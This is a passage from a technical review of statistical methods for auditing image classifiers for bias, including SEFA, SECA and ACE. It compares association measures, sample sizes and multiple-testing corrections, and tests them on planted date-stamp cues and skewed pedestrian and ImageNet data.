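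The formula divides the difference between the two means by the spread of the feature, so multiplying every saliency value by ten would not change r. A cue with low saliency can therefore rank as high as one with high saliency if the difference between the classes is consistent. For example, "long AND grey" had a mean saliency of 0.149 in the women's images and 0.006 in the men's, and r was −0.42. A shark's head had a mean of only 0.021 in the shark images and 0 in the lobster images, but r was −0.43. Soilis had to leave the tench out of this comparison because the point-biserial correlation works only with two classes.

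### Association rules

Chi-square tests only the columns that the auditor has built, and SECA's exploratory search stops at pairs of features. Association rules can reach longer combinations. Researchers first used them to study supermarket purchases, with rules such as "90% of customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". In SEFA, the left side of a rule is one or more features and the right side is a predicted label. For the rule "short → man", the counts in the first table give:

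| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Support | share of all images with both the feature and the label | 140/400 = 35% |
| Confidence | share of images with the feature that have the label | 140/158 ≈ 89% |
| Lift | confidence divided by the label's share of all images | 0.89/0.50 ≈ 1.77 |

A lift of 1 means that the feature and the label are independent, and a lift near 0 means that they rarely occur together. Soilis ranks rules by lift because confidence doesn't account for how common the label is. A confidence of 89% would be unimpressive if the classifier labelled 90% of all images "man".

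He finds the rules with Apriori, which starts with the frequent single features, combines them into pairs, keeps the frequent pairs, and continues to longer combinations. It finds every combination above the chosen frequency, because a combination can't be more common than its rarest part. In the collection with planted city names, "hour" and "city" are both common, so Apriori would combine them, while SECA's exploratory search could miss the pair.

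On the vehicle task, one rule combined a white vehicle side, a black tyre and an orange stripe, and had a lift of 1.73 for "ambulance". For the pedestrians, the longest combination, "long AND grey AND black", ranked first with a lift of 1.75, though eight of the top ten features were also in the top ten by Cramér's V.

Lift has the opposite weakness to V because it doesn't account for how often the feature appears. If a feature occurs in only one class, its confidence is 1 and its lift is 1 divided by that class's share of the sample. On the fish task, the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19. They included "tench body", with a support of 0.25, and "tench head AND fingers", with a support of 0.10.

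When Soilis kept only rules with a support of at least 0.2, nine of the top ten features matched those ranked by V. But this filter also removes rare cues. A brown claw that appears in 21% of the lobster images has a support of about 0.07 when the three classes are equally common, so the filter would remove it.

A single annotation mistake can also change a ranking by lift. In the collection where women had white date stamps and men had yellow ones, the annotator recorded a white year in 74 images of women and, by mistake, in one image of a man. This error lowered the feature's lift from 2 to 1.97 and put it in 11th place, behind weaker features tied at 2, although its V was still 0.72.

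### Decision trees

A *decision tree* predicts the label through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The algorithm chooses the feature that best separates the labels, splits the images by whether they have it, then repeats this within each group. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a rule that can combine the presence of some features with the absence of others. The auditor can compute an importance score for each feature, which measures how much its splits contributed to separating the labels.

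Soilis trained a decision tree on 300 annotated pedestrian images with 78 columns for elements and attributes. He left out the pairs because they would have raised the number of columns to 273. "Long" had the highest importance at 0.275, followed by "road" at 0.058 and "car" at 0.045. One path is "NOT long AND NOT ear AND NOT background AND NOT black AND NOT road". According to Balayn and colleagues, it ends in the label "man" and is correct for 96% of the 25 images it covers. Soilis describes another path with the same first four conditions but with a road present, which covers only four images and ends in "woman".

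Soilis suggests that paths like this could help an auditor find unusual cases of bias, but four images are weak evidence that the classifier associates roads with women. An algorithm that can choose among 78 features will often find one that happens to separate a handful of images. This is *overfitting*, where a model learns patterns in its training sample that do not hold in new data. Balayn and colleagues conclude that the tree overfits because it has many features and few images. They cite the low importance scores and the background elements that appear as important as the ear and neck. They recommend reading individual features only from the top levels and keeping only rules with high accuracy, while checking how many images each rule covers. Testing the rules on annotated images that the algorithm had not seen would check for overfitting more directly.

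Trees can also give little importance to a cue that duplicates another. In the collection with white and yellow stamps, "yellow" had an importance of 0.92 and "white" only 0.051, although their V scores were 0.94 and 0.83. Once the tree has split the images by whether they contain yellow, the white stamps add almost no information. Testing each feature separately is therefore better for an auditor who wants a complete list of cues. Soilis also preferred the statistical tests, partly because the auditor can define any combination and measure it.

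### Mutual information

Information theory offers other ways to measure association from the same counts. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares how often a feature x and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = ln[ P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ].

The expression inside the logarithm is the lift, so PMI ranks individual rules in exactly the same order. *Mutual information* is the average PMI over all the cells of the contingency table, weighted by their probabilities:

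I = Σ P(x, y) ln[ P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ].

Because of this weighting, a rare feature contributes little, as with V. In large samples, 2N times the mutual information is usually close to chi-square when the association is weak. *Normalised PMI*, or nPMI, is a compromise between the two approaches:

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−ln P(x, y)).

It is 1 when the feature and the label always occur together and 0 when they are independent. The denominator is large for rare pairs, which reduces their scores. The next table compares the measures for three features that appear only in lobster images. Soilis reported the V scores, and the other values assume three classes of equal size.

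| Feature | Share of lobster images | V | Lift | Mutual information | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster claw | 80% | 0.85 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Brown lobster claw | 21% | 0.39 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Spotted lobster claw | 4% | 0.17 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Lift is the same for all three features, while mutual information falls even more steeply than V. nPMI also falls, but less steeply than V for the spotted claw.

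### How the measure changes the list

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, tested how much the choice of measure matters on a much larger table. They used Open Images, a public collection with millions of images and nearly 20,000 different labels, and looked for labels associated with "woman" or "man". Unlike SEFA, this method needs no human descriptions or saliency maps, because it compares the machine-generated labels with each other. For each label y and each measure A, they computed an association gap:

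G(y) = A(woman, y) − A(man, y).

They then ranked the labels by this gap. One measure was demographic parity, the difference between the share of women's images with the label and the share of men's. Another was PMI, whose gap simplifies to ln[P(y | woman) / P(y | man)] and so depends on the ratio of the two shares. Suppose a rare label appears in 0.2% of the women's images and 0.02% of the men's, and a common label appears in 50% and 40%. Demographic parity ranks the common label higher because its gap is 10 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the rare label. PMI ranks the rare label higher because it is 10 times as frequent in the women's images as in the men's, while the common label is only 1.25 times as frequent.

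The resulting lists were very different. For the 100 labels with the largest gaps under each measure, Aka and colleagues counted the images that carried the label:

| Measure | Rarest label in the top 100 | Most common label in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 15 images | 10,551 images |
| nPMI | 34 images | 270,748 images |
| Demographic parity | 6,104 images | 785,045 images |
| Kendall's τ_b | 6,104 images | 785,045 images |

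The labels most skewed toward women by demographic parity included "Happiness" (117,562 images) and "Beauty" (562,445). The most skewed by PMI included "Treggings" (126) and "Lace Wig" (70). The nPMI list included both "Long Hair" (56,832) and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle with only 140 images. Two other measures in the study, a squared version of PMI and the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, shared only seven of their top 100 labels.

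In theory, the PMI gap does not depend on how common a label is, but rare labels still dominated the list because they can reach extreme ratios by chance. If a label appears with eight women and one man, one more man halves the ratio. Aka and colleagues conclude that nPMI is the most useful measure because it finds both rare and common labels. Their printed formula for nPMI omits the minus sign in the denominator, so using it as written reverses the sign of the scores.

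The study did not include chi-square or V, but its results for Kendall's τ_b give some indication of how V would behave. For two yes-or-no variables, the standard τ_b equals V with a sign added. Aka and colleagues count pairs of images slightly differently, so their result does not apply exactly to V. Still, their result and the lobster example both suggest that V favours common features.

Their preference for nPMI is reasonable for an audit that should cover labels of every frequency. But they had no independent record of which associations the classifier had learned, so they could not test whether nPMI finds more real biases than the other measures. They also left open whether it works as well with few labels, as in SEFA's tasks. *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces* (2022) does not settle the question either, because it uses nPMI for all its experiments, partly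 for consistency.

That work does raise a problem that affects the choice of measure for SEFA. A car image may lack a "butterfly" label only because nobody checked for butterflies. Similarly, a zero in SEFA's table may mean that the feature is absent or that annotators missed it. Suppose annotators missed half the lobster claws at random, recording them in 40% of the lobster images instead of 80%. V would fall from 0.85 to 0.55, but lift and PMI would not change, because the annotators would still have recorded claws only in lobster images. An auditor who suspects that annotators are missing a cue should therefore also sort the features by lift and check the images behind any rare feature near the top.

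## How many images are needed and which associations are noise

Annotating images is slow. At the average pace of the crowd workers in the SECA trial, three people describing the same 300 images would need 42 hours in total. This gives an auditor a reason to stop early, but a small sample can hide a real association or produce a false one by chance.

### The sampling experiment

Soilis measured how well small samples reproduce the results of a larger one. He used four classifiers: one for pedestrians, one for ambulances and moving vans, and two for lobsters, sharks and tench, one of which he had fine-tuned on those three classes. He drew 400 of each task's 800 annotated images at random as a reference and recorded which features were significant at the 0.05 level, along with their V. He then drew samples of 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 400 images, ran the same tests on each, and compared the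 results with the reference. He repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

Recall is again the share of the reference's significant features that are also significant in the smaller sample, and precision is the share of the smaller sample's significant features that are also significant in the reference.

Balayn and colleagues report the experiment for SECA, but they drew the smaller samples only from the 400 images outside the reference. Soilis drew them from all 800 images, so on average half the images in each sample were also in the reference. The precision and error figures below from Balayn and colleagues are for the fish task.

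| | SEFA | SECA |
|---|---|---|
| V above 0.4 | found reliably with about 100 images | found with 100 images |
| V from 0.2 to 0.4 | found reliably with about 300 images | recall at least 0.9 with 200 images, close to 1 with 300 |
| V below 0.2 | not found reliably even with 400 images | not found reliably even with 400 images |
| Precision | about 0.7 for pedestrians, 0.8 for the other tasks | 0.93 with 200 images, 0.90 with 300 |
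| Average error in V | below 0.05 after 150 to 170 images | 0.2 with 20 images, 0.026 with 300 |

SECA has higher precision than SEFA, even though the overlap between samples should have raised the SEFA figures. SECA combines only features that have already proved significant, so fewer columns could pass by chance, which may explain the difference.

The average error in V understates the uncertainty about a single feature. If a feature appears in half the images and its true V is 0.4, 95% of samples of 300 images will give a V between about 0.3 and 0.5. An auditor should therefore not give much weight to small differences in rank.

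### What a sample of a given size can detect

These results agree with what we would expect from the chi-square test. With two classes, a feature passes the 0.05 cutoff when N × V² exceeds 3.84. A standard approximation gives the probability that a feature passes:

| True V | 100 images | 200 images | 300 images | 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 29% | 41% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 81% | 93% | 98% |
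| 0.3 | 85% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Features with a V below 0.2 are therefore not necessarily noise. A test on 400 images would miss a real association with a V of 0.1 about half the time, and the reference is one sample of 400 images. Tests on two such samples would often give different results for this feature.

Precision fell as the samples grew. Soilis counted the significant features missing from the reference. Those with a V of 0.2 or less became more common from about 100 images in the two-class tasks and about 150 in the fish tasks. He attributes this to sampling noise, but the significance cutoff explains why the increase starts where it does. With two classes, chi-square has to exceed 3.84, so a feature with a V of 0.2 or less cannot be significant with fewer than 96 images. With three classes, chi-square has to exceed 5.99,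 which raises the minimum to 150 images.

The vehicle and pedestrian tasks needed similar numbers of images, even though the vehicle images had 103 different elements and attributes and the pedestrian images had 68. Soilis had expected tasks with more classes or more varied images to need more annotation. He suggests that vehicle features occur together more often, which offsets their variety. A simpler explanation is that the chance of detecting a feature depends mainly on its V and the sample size, and he had already grouped the features by V. The tasks did differ in their share of strong features. In the fine-tuned fish task, 2.02% of features had a V of at least 0.5, compared with 0.03% in the vehicle task.

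### Agreement between samples is not accuracy

The reference is also a sample, so the experiment measures whether results are repeatable, not whether they are true. The reference and the smaller samples share the same saliency maps and annotator, so a cue that the maps don't show or the annotator overlooks will be absent from all of them, and its absence will not lower recall.

A misleading feature can also be repeatable. In the collection with city names, "coat" had a V of 0.19, apparently because the coats were next to the text. With the 300 images that Balayn and colleagues annotated, this gives a chi-square of about 11 and a p-value of about 0.001. Annotating more images would make the coat look even more important.

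In the vehicle and fish tasks, most of the 800 images came from ImageNet's training data, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. Classifiers usually label their own training images more accurately than new ones, so the associations with the predicted labels could differ for new images.

### Testing thousands of features

At the 0.05 level, a feature with no association with the predicted label has about a one in twenty chance of passing the test. If none of the 1,265 features in the pedestrian table were associated with the label, about 63 would pass. The NOT columns bring the total to 3,932, of which about 197 would pass. Neither work's methods section describes a correction for this *multiple testing* problem. Some columns of random annotation errors would also pass, although Balayn and colleagues expect the significance tests to filter out annotation errors.

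The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. For 3,932 tests, this gives a cutoff of 0.05/3,932, or about 0.000013. To pass, a feature needs a chi-square of about 19, or a V of about 0.25 with 300 images. For 1,265 tests, it needs a V of about 0.24.

Soilis's rule of discarding features with a V of 0.2 or less does much of the same work, although he based it on the recall results and a few examples of rare features. With 300 images and two classes, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of 300 × 0.2² = 12. The protection depends heavily on the sample size:

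| Images | Chi-square at V = 0.2 | p-value | Chance features among 1,265 | Chance features among 3,932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.046 | 58 | 179 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.005 | 6 | 18 |
| 300 | 12 | 0.0005 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 400 | 16 | 0.00006 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With 100 images, the 0.2 cutoff for V is hardly stricter than requiring a p-value below 0.05. An auditor who stops at 100 images should rely only on features with a V above roughly 0.4, about the threshold a Bonferroni correction would give.

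The 0.2 cutoff is also weaker when there are more classes. With 300 images, a V of 0.2 has a p-value of 0.0025 for three classes and about 0.21 for ten, so it would not be significant with ten classes. Soilis and Balayn et al. tested only tasks with two or three classes, and both call for experiments with more classes.

Soilis describes features below 0.2 as outliers that come from the particular sample, and gives the rare spotted lobster claw as an example. But sharks and tench don't have claws, so this association is almost certainly real.

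### A milder correction

An auditor who is exploring can tolerate a few false leads, since someone will check them later. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false results among the features the auditor keeps, suits this purpose better than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of keeping any false result.

Benjamini and Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i where

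p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q.

Here q is the share of false results that the auditor will accept, such as 0.05. The auditor keeps every feature up to the last position where the condition holds. Suppose the table has 1,265 columns and that position is 100. The p-value there is at most 100/1,265 × 0.05, or about 0.004. With 300 images and two classes, this corresponds to a V of about 0.17. The auditor would keep 100 features and expect no more than about five of them to be false.

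The columns overlap, which complicates both corrections. "Hour AND city" shares many of its 1s with "hour", and a NOT column has exactly the same p-value as the column it reverses. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because it counts these overlapping columns as separate tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence, but not for every pattern of overlap.

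A *permutation test* accounts for the overlaps between columns. The auditor shuffles the predicted labels among the images, recalculates V for every column and records the highest value. Shuffling removes any real association with the labels but leaves the overlaps unchanged. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor can set the threshold so that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed it.

### Features that appear in only a few images

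In the pedestrian task, a combination of features appeared in 2.5% of the images on average, or seven to eight images in a sample of 300. With two equal classes, the expected count is below 4 in two of the four cells. Many columns therefore fall below the usual minimum expected count of 5.

Suppose annotators record a feature in four of 300 images, and the classifier labels all four "woman". If the classes are the same size, chi-square is 4.05 and the p-value is 0.044, so the association is significant at the 0.05 level. But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, because four images would all fall in the same class by chance about one time in eight.

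The *continuity correction*, which Frank Yates introduced in 1934, brings chi-square closer to the exact result for tables with two rows and two columns. It subtracts 0.5 from the size of each difference before squaring:

χ² = Σ (|O − E| − 0.5)² / E.

In this example the corrected chi-square is 2.28 and the p-value is 0.13.

The correction is meant for the p-value, not for V. A Virginia Commonwealth University guide specifies the uncorrected chi-square for phi, which equals V in a two-by-two table. Soilis used SciPy, whose contingency-table function applies the correction to two-by-two tables by default, and his results suggest that he left it on. If red hair appears in eight of 200 women's images and none of 200 men's, V is 0.14 without the correction and 0.125 with it, and he reports 0.12.

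The correction has a small effect on V, but it moves rare features further down the list and makes them less likely to pass by chance. If Soilis did use it, the estimates of 63 and 197 features passing by chance are probably too high.

### Why V is too high in small samples

V cannot be negative, so when there is no association, random variation can only push it above 0. With k classes and a feature independent of the label, χ²/N averages (k − 1)/(N − 1), and the square root of this is a typical V from chance alone. With two classes, it is about 0.06 for 300 images, 0.10 for 100 and 0.23 for 20. With ten classes and 300 images, it is about 0.17.

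Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposed subtracting this average and making a small adjustment to the denominator. For a feature that is either present or absent, in a sample much larger than the number of classes, the corrected value is

Ṽ = √( max(0, χ²/N − (k − 1)/(N − 1)) / (1 − 1/(N − 1)) ).

The following examples show how much difference it makes:

| Classes | Images | V | Corrected V |
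|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 |

In Bergsma's simulations, the corrected measure performed about as well as the ordinary one for two-by-two tables and better for larger ones. Its advantage grew as tables got larger and samples got smaller. The correction therefore matters little for the pedestrian task, but an auditor should use it for a classifier with many classes. Yanagida's R function *cor.cramer* includes it as an option.

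Selecting the highest scores introduces a bias that Bergsma's correction does not remove. Some features rank high in a long list partly because chance raised their V in that sample, and their V will tend to be lower in new images. An auditor can check for this by annotating new images and testing only the top features on them. With ten features, two classes and 100 new images, a Bonferroni correction requires a V of only about 0.28, because there are so few tests.

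### Several photographs of the same person

All these calculations assume that the images are independent, but some pedestrians appear in more than one photograph. According to Soilis, the collection's creators put all the photographs of a person in the same training, validation or test set. This keeps people in the training images out of the test images, but an auditor's sample can still include the same person more than once.

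In an extreme case, a sample of 300 images might show 150 people twice each, with identical rows for each pair. A V of 0.2 would still give a chi-square of 12, but with only 150 independent observations, the appropriate chi-square would be 6, and the p-value would be 0.014 instead of 0.0005. About 56 of 3,932 features would then reach a V of 0.2 by chance, instead of two.

The real effect should be smaller, since only some people appear more than once and their photographs are not identical. But repeated people could also make the sampling experiment look more successful than it was. Even in the SECA version, where the reference and the smaller samples shared no images, the same person could appear in both.

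If the dataset identifies the people, the auditor can keep one photograph of each person. Otherwise, the auditor can look for photographs with matching clothes and backgrounds and remove the obvious repeats before annotation.

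## What the tests recover when the bias is known

To check whether a list of features is correct, and not merely repeatable, an experimenter has to know what the classifier uses. Soilis arranged this by planting date stamps in pedestrian photographs from street cameras, which he had cropped to the head and upper body. He made four collections:

| Collection | Women's pictures | Men's pictures |
|---|---|---|
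| Colour | white date | yellow date |
| Time | date | date and time |
| Colour and time | half a white date, half a yellow date and time | half a yellow date, half a white date and time |
| City | half a date, half a date, time and city | half a date and time, half a date and city |

For each collection, he took Inception-V3, already trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a two-output layer, and trained all its layers further on the stamped pictures. The four classifiers each labelled at least 98.98% of their test pictures correctly, compared with 76.25% for the classifier trained on the ordinary photographs. The stamps he added must account for most of the gain. One annotator then described the salient areas in 200 random test pictures from each collection.

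### White and yellow dates

In the colour collection, the three most informative entries in the ranked list were "yellow-year" with a V of 0.96, "yellow" with 0.94 and "white" with 0.83. An auditor who did not know about the stamps would see at once that something yellow containing a year is associated with one of the labels. "Yellow" probably scored slightly lower than "yellow-year" because a few women wore something yellow, which adds a 1 to the "yellow" column but not to the "yellow-year" column.

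The scores do not show whether the classifier uses yellow, white or both. Every picture has exactly one stamp, so a stamp that is not yellow is white. Three different classifiers would therefore label the whole collection identically:

| Classifier | White stamp | Yellow stamp | No stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for yellow, otherwise answers "woman" | woman | man | woman |
| Looks for white, otherwise answers "man" | woman | man | man |
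| Looks for both colours | woman | man | depends on the rest of the picture |

If the annotator recorded every stamp, both colours would have a V of 1 for all three classifiers. Only a picture outside the collection, such as one without a stamp, could tell the classifiers apart.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.83 may mean that the classifier relies more on yellow, which could have led the maps to mark fewer of the white dates. The pairs give this some support, because "white-year" scored only 0.72 and white shirts can't affect that column. But white dates on pale clothing may also be harder for an annotator to read under a heatmap, and V doesn't show which explanation is correct.

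### Dates with and without a time

In the time collection, "hour" and "minute" both had a V of 0.93. With two equal classes, we would expect this if the annotator recorded an hour in about 93% of the men's pictures and none of the women's. Balayn and colleagues report the same scores but associate the hour and minute with women. This must be a slip, because the times are on the men's pictures in both their own description of the collection and the thesis.

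The women's pictures have only a date, and the maps often marked the empty place where the time appears on the men's pictures instead of the date. Soilis infers that the classifier had learned to check whether a time was present. This makes sense, because the date appears in both classes and can't help separate them.

An annotator can't name something that is missing, so Soilis added the NOT columns. "NOT hour" and "NOT minute" each had a V of 0.93. A column and its NOT version always have the same V, so these scores add no statistical evidence, but they make the result easier to read because the list now contains an entry for the women's pictures.

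Soilis interprets the "day" column, with a V of 0.24, as a weak trace of the date planted on the women's pictures, but the column is more likely associated with the men's. An hour and a day can only occur together on a man's picture, and the V of 0.63 for this combination means that the annotator recorded a day on at least 57% of the men's pictures. The percentage for women was probably lower if the maps often missed the dates on their pictures. Either way, "day" ranked 39th, and an auditor who read it as a cue for "woman" would have misunderstood the classifier.

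### Cues that need a combination

The collection with both colours and times tests whether the pair columns are necessary, since neither "yellow" nor "hour" separates the classes on its own. As expected, neither word appears in the full list of features that Soilis printed. The pairs "yellow-hour" and "yellow-minute" came first, each with a V of 0.60, followed by "white-minute" at 0.53 and "white-hour" at 0.52.

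A score of 0.60 may look weak for a cue that the classifier follows almost perfectly, but it is close to the most that this pair can reach. Suppose the sample has 100 pictures of each class, and "yellow-hour" appears in 50 of the women's and none of the men's:

| Predicted label | yellow-hour | no yellow-hour |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 50 (expected 25) | 50 (expected 75) |
| man | 0 (expected 25) | 100 (expected 75) |

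Every count differs from its expected value by 25, so

χ² = 2 × 25²/25 + 2 × 25²/75 ≈ 66.7, and V = √(66.7/200) ≈ 0.58.

The reported 0.60 is slightly higher because a random sample will not contain exactly half of each kind of stamp. The classifier needs a different pair for each half of each class, but V measures one pair at a time. An auditor who did not know about the planting would therefore see a moderate score and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier used the stamps only some of the time.

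The city collection should give the same V of 0.58 for each of its four combinations. "City AND NOT hour", which identifies half the men, scored 0.46, and "city AND hour", which identifies half the women, scored 0.45. "Hour AND NOT city", which identifies the other half of the men, scored 0.42. Balayn and colleagues also list "NOT city AND NOT minute", which describes the women who have only a date and scored 0.50.

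These scores are lower than expected because the table recorded the stamps incompletely. If "city AND hour" was never recorded for a man, a V of 0.45 means that the annotator recorded it in about 34% of the women's pictures, although 50% of them show it. A combination is recorded only when the map marks both parts and the annotator names both, so it is missed more often than a single feature.

### Associations that nobody planted

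We know what is on every stamp, so we can calculate what V would have been if the maps and the annotator had missed nothing, and compare it with the V that Soilis reported. "None" means that the feature is equally common in both classes.

| Collection | Feature | Women's pictures showing it | Men's pictures showing it | Expected V | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yellow-year | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.96 |
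| Colour | year | 100% | 100% | none | 0.36 |
| Time | hour | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.93 |
| Time | day | 100% | 100% | none | 0.24 |
| Colour and time | yellow-hour | 50% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Colour and time | yellow-year | 50% | 50% | none | 0.37 |
| City | city AND hour | 50% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| City | city AND day | 50% | 50% | none | 0.45 |

The tests recover all the planted cues, but they also flag four associations that do not exist in the pictures. Chance does not explain these four, because with 200 pictures a V of 0.37 gives a chi-square of about 27, far above the cutoff of 3.84.

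In the colour collection, the scores for the yellow and white pairs imply that the annotator recorded a year in about 96% of the men's pictures and around 70% of the women's, and a day in roughly 80% and 34%. Every picture shows both a year and a day, so the difference comes from what the maps marked and what the annotator named.

An auditor can learn something from this kind of association about where the classifier is sensitive, but can easily misread it. Soilis counts "city AND day" among the features that capture the planted bias. In that bias, a date with a city belongs to a man if there is no time and to a woman if there is one. An auditor who knew only that "city AND day" had a V of 0.45 could not tell which label the classifier would give to a picture with just a date and a city.

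Other entries name features other than the stamps. In the colour collection, "shirt" had the tenth-highest score, with a V of 0.62. It was probably associated with the women, because the list combines shirts with white years but never with yellow ones. Shirts were not among the top ten features for the classifier trained on ordinary photographs, so the salient areas around the white years most likely extended onto the clothes.

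Balayn and colleagues justify the cutoff by stating that possibly irrelevant features, such as the coats in the city collection, always scored below 0.2 in these experiments. But their scores for the planted cues match those in the thesis, and the thesis's full list for the colour collection includes the shirt, which neither a cutoff of 0.2 nor one of 0.6 would remove.

### Men from the front, women from behind

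A stamp is an artificial cue, and real datasets are more often skewed in what they happen to show. The pedestrian dataset records whether each person faces the camera, and Soilis used this to select men seen from the front and women seen from behind. He expected a classifier trained on this selection to look for faces and the backs of heads. The table compares it with the classifier trained on the ordinary photographs, using 300 annotated pictures for each:

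| Feature | Associated label | Ordinary photographs | Skewed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hair | woman | not significant | 0.71 |
| long | woman | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| neck | man | about 0.2 | 0.61 |
| cheek | man | not in the top ten | 0.48 |
| short | man | 0.43 | not in the top ten |

The list changed as expected. For the ordinary photographs, hair length mattered, but not whether hair was present, since nearly everyone has some. In the skewed selection, hair of any kind was associated with "woman" and parts of the face with "man". Balayn and colleagues report that "hair AND NOT nose" scored even higher than "hair", which fits a classifier that recognises the back of a head.

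The association for hair is better evidence than the one for cheeks. Cheeks are visible only from the front, and in this selection only men face the camera, so any reasonably accurate classifier whose maps fall on people's heads would produce an association between cheeks and "man", whatever features it used to decide. Hair is visible from both sides, so its high score means that the maps marked it much more often on women. Even this could partly reflect hair filling more of the picture when someone is seen from behind.

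The accuracy also leaves some doubt about how fully this classifier had learned the bias. A program that could reliably tell front from back would label every picture in the selection correctly, but the trained classifier labeled 90.46% correctly. The stamp experiments came much closer to testing a known bias.

Soilis raises a further problem with the ordinary photographs. The maps sometimes marked only part of a person's hair, but the annotators could see the whole photograph and wrote "long" or "short". The classifier might have responded to the texture or position of that patch, in which case the annotators added the idea of length themselves. Balayn and colleagues write that the classifier relies mainly on the stereotype of long and short hair. The scores are consistent with that claim but do not establish it.

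### Sharks in water and lobsters on plates

In the fish task, the skew was already in ImageNet, where each of the three animals has its own typical background. Soilis compared Inception-V3 as trained on all of ImageNet with a version fine-tuned on only these three classes. Accuracy rose from 88% to 97.56%. He and Balayn and colleagues expected the fine-tuned version to depend more on the backgrounds, and the SECA scores are as follows:

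| Feature | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| tench body | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| face | not listed | 0.65 |
| grass | not listed | 0.58 |
| trees | not listed | 0.47 |
| plate | 0.31 (white plate) | 0.35 |

The clearest change is that faces, grass and trees, the surroundings of the tench, entered the printed list only after fine-tuning. In the thesis, the two versions shared only five of their top ten features, and the new ones included blue water and the colour green.

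Balayn and colleagues' table lists water at 0.60 and white plates at 0.31 for the original classifier, both well above their cutoff of 0.2. This contradicts their statement that the test did not identify such background features as relevant before fine-tuning. The rise for plates after fine-tuning is within the sampling error for 300 pictures, and the rise for water is not much larger. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the association with water, but it did not create it. This is unsurprising, because the original classifier had also learned from ImageNet's pictures of sharks in the sea.

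The higher accuracy is also not good evidence that the classifier had come to rely on the background. The original network assigns one of 1,000 labels and can mistake a tench for another fish. The fine-tuned network only has to distinguish three very different animals, which is easier even for a classifier that doesn't use the background.

The vehicle task shows that fine-tuning does not always push a classifier toward the background. Before fine-tuning, the strongest feature for separating ambulances from moving vans was a stripe, with a V of 0.50. Afterwards, the strongest was a light (0.61), followed by a blue light (0.53), crosses (0.39) and the road (0.32). A person would also use lights and crosses to recognise an ambulance. The road is the only obvious background feature in the list, although Balayn and colleagues had expected background features here too.

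Soilis also checked whether the list depends on the classifier. He ran SEFA on the fish task with VGG16, an older network with an accuracy of 80.67%, and compared the result with the original result from Inception-V3. Seven of the top ten features were the same. The shark's head entered the top ten for VGG16 with a V of 0.80, while the tench's head fell from tenth to 17th. Some of this reshuffling is sampling error, since many scores were close. But the larger differences suggest that the list reflects the classifier as well as the photographs. Nobody knew what either network used, so the comparison can't show that either list was right.

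### What ACE does differently

ACE is the automatic method that both works chose as a comparison. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed it to find concepts without asking anyone to name or supply them. It has three steps:

1. A program cuts each picture of a class into patches at three levels of detail, with about 15, 50 and 80 patches per picture. Large patches can capture whole objects, and small ones textures and colours.
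2. ACE enlarges each patch to the classifier's input size and passes it through the network. It groups patches that produce similar activations in one of the later layers, and discards those that do not fit any group well.
3. ACE scores each group with TCAV. It shifts the network's activations for pictures of the class slightly toward those of the group, and counts the share of pictures for which the score of the class goes up.

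For each class, ACE outputs groups of patches and gives each group a score from 0 to 1. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on 100 ImageNet classes and found some cues that looked spurious. The most important group for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected included a jersey. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important and the asphalt was not.

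They also tested whether people could make sense of the groups. Thirty participants had to find the odd one out among six patches and were right 99% of the time. Agreement was lower when participants had to describe a group in a single word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. Soilis also had trouble naming the groups.

### SEFA and ACE on the same classifiers

Soilis ran both methods on the pedestrian, vehicle and fish classifiers without planted cues. He annotated 300 pictures per task for SEFA, and named ACE's groups himself by looking at ten patches from each. If at least three patches showed the same element, he counted it, and he joined alternatives with OR. Some of the highest-scoring features for each label were:

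| Label | SEFA (V) | ACE (TCAV score) |
|---|---|---|
| man | short hair (0.52) | grey (1.0); white or grey shirt (1.0) |
| woman | long hair (0.58) | grey road or pavement (1.0); brown hair or background (0.97) |
| ambulance | window AND stripe (0.51) | black bumper (1.0); orange or red (1.0) |
| moving van | underside of the vehicle (0.30) | black underside of the vehicle (0.69) |
| lobster | claw (0.90) | orange body (1.0); white dish (0.86) |
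| shark | body (0.78) | blue water or blue shark body (1.0) |
| tench | body (0.84) | beige fingers or greenish-yellow tench body (0.91) |

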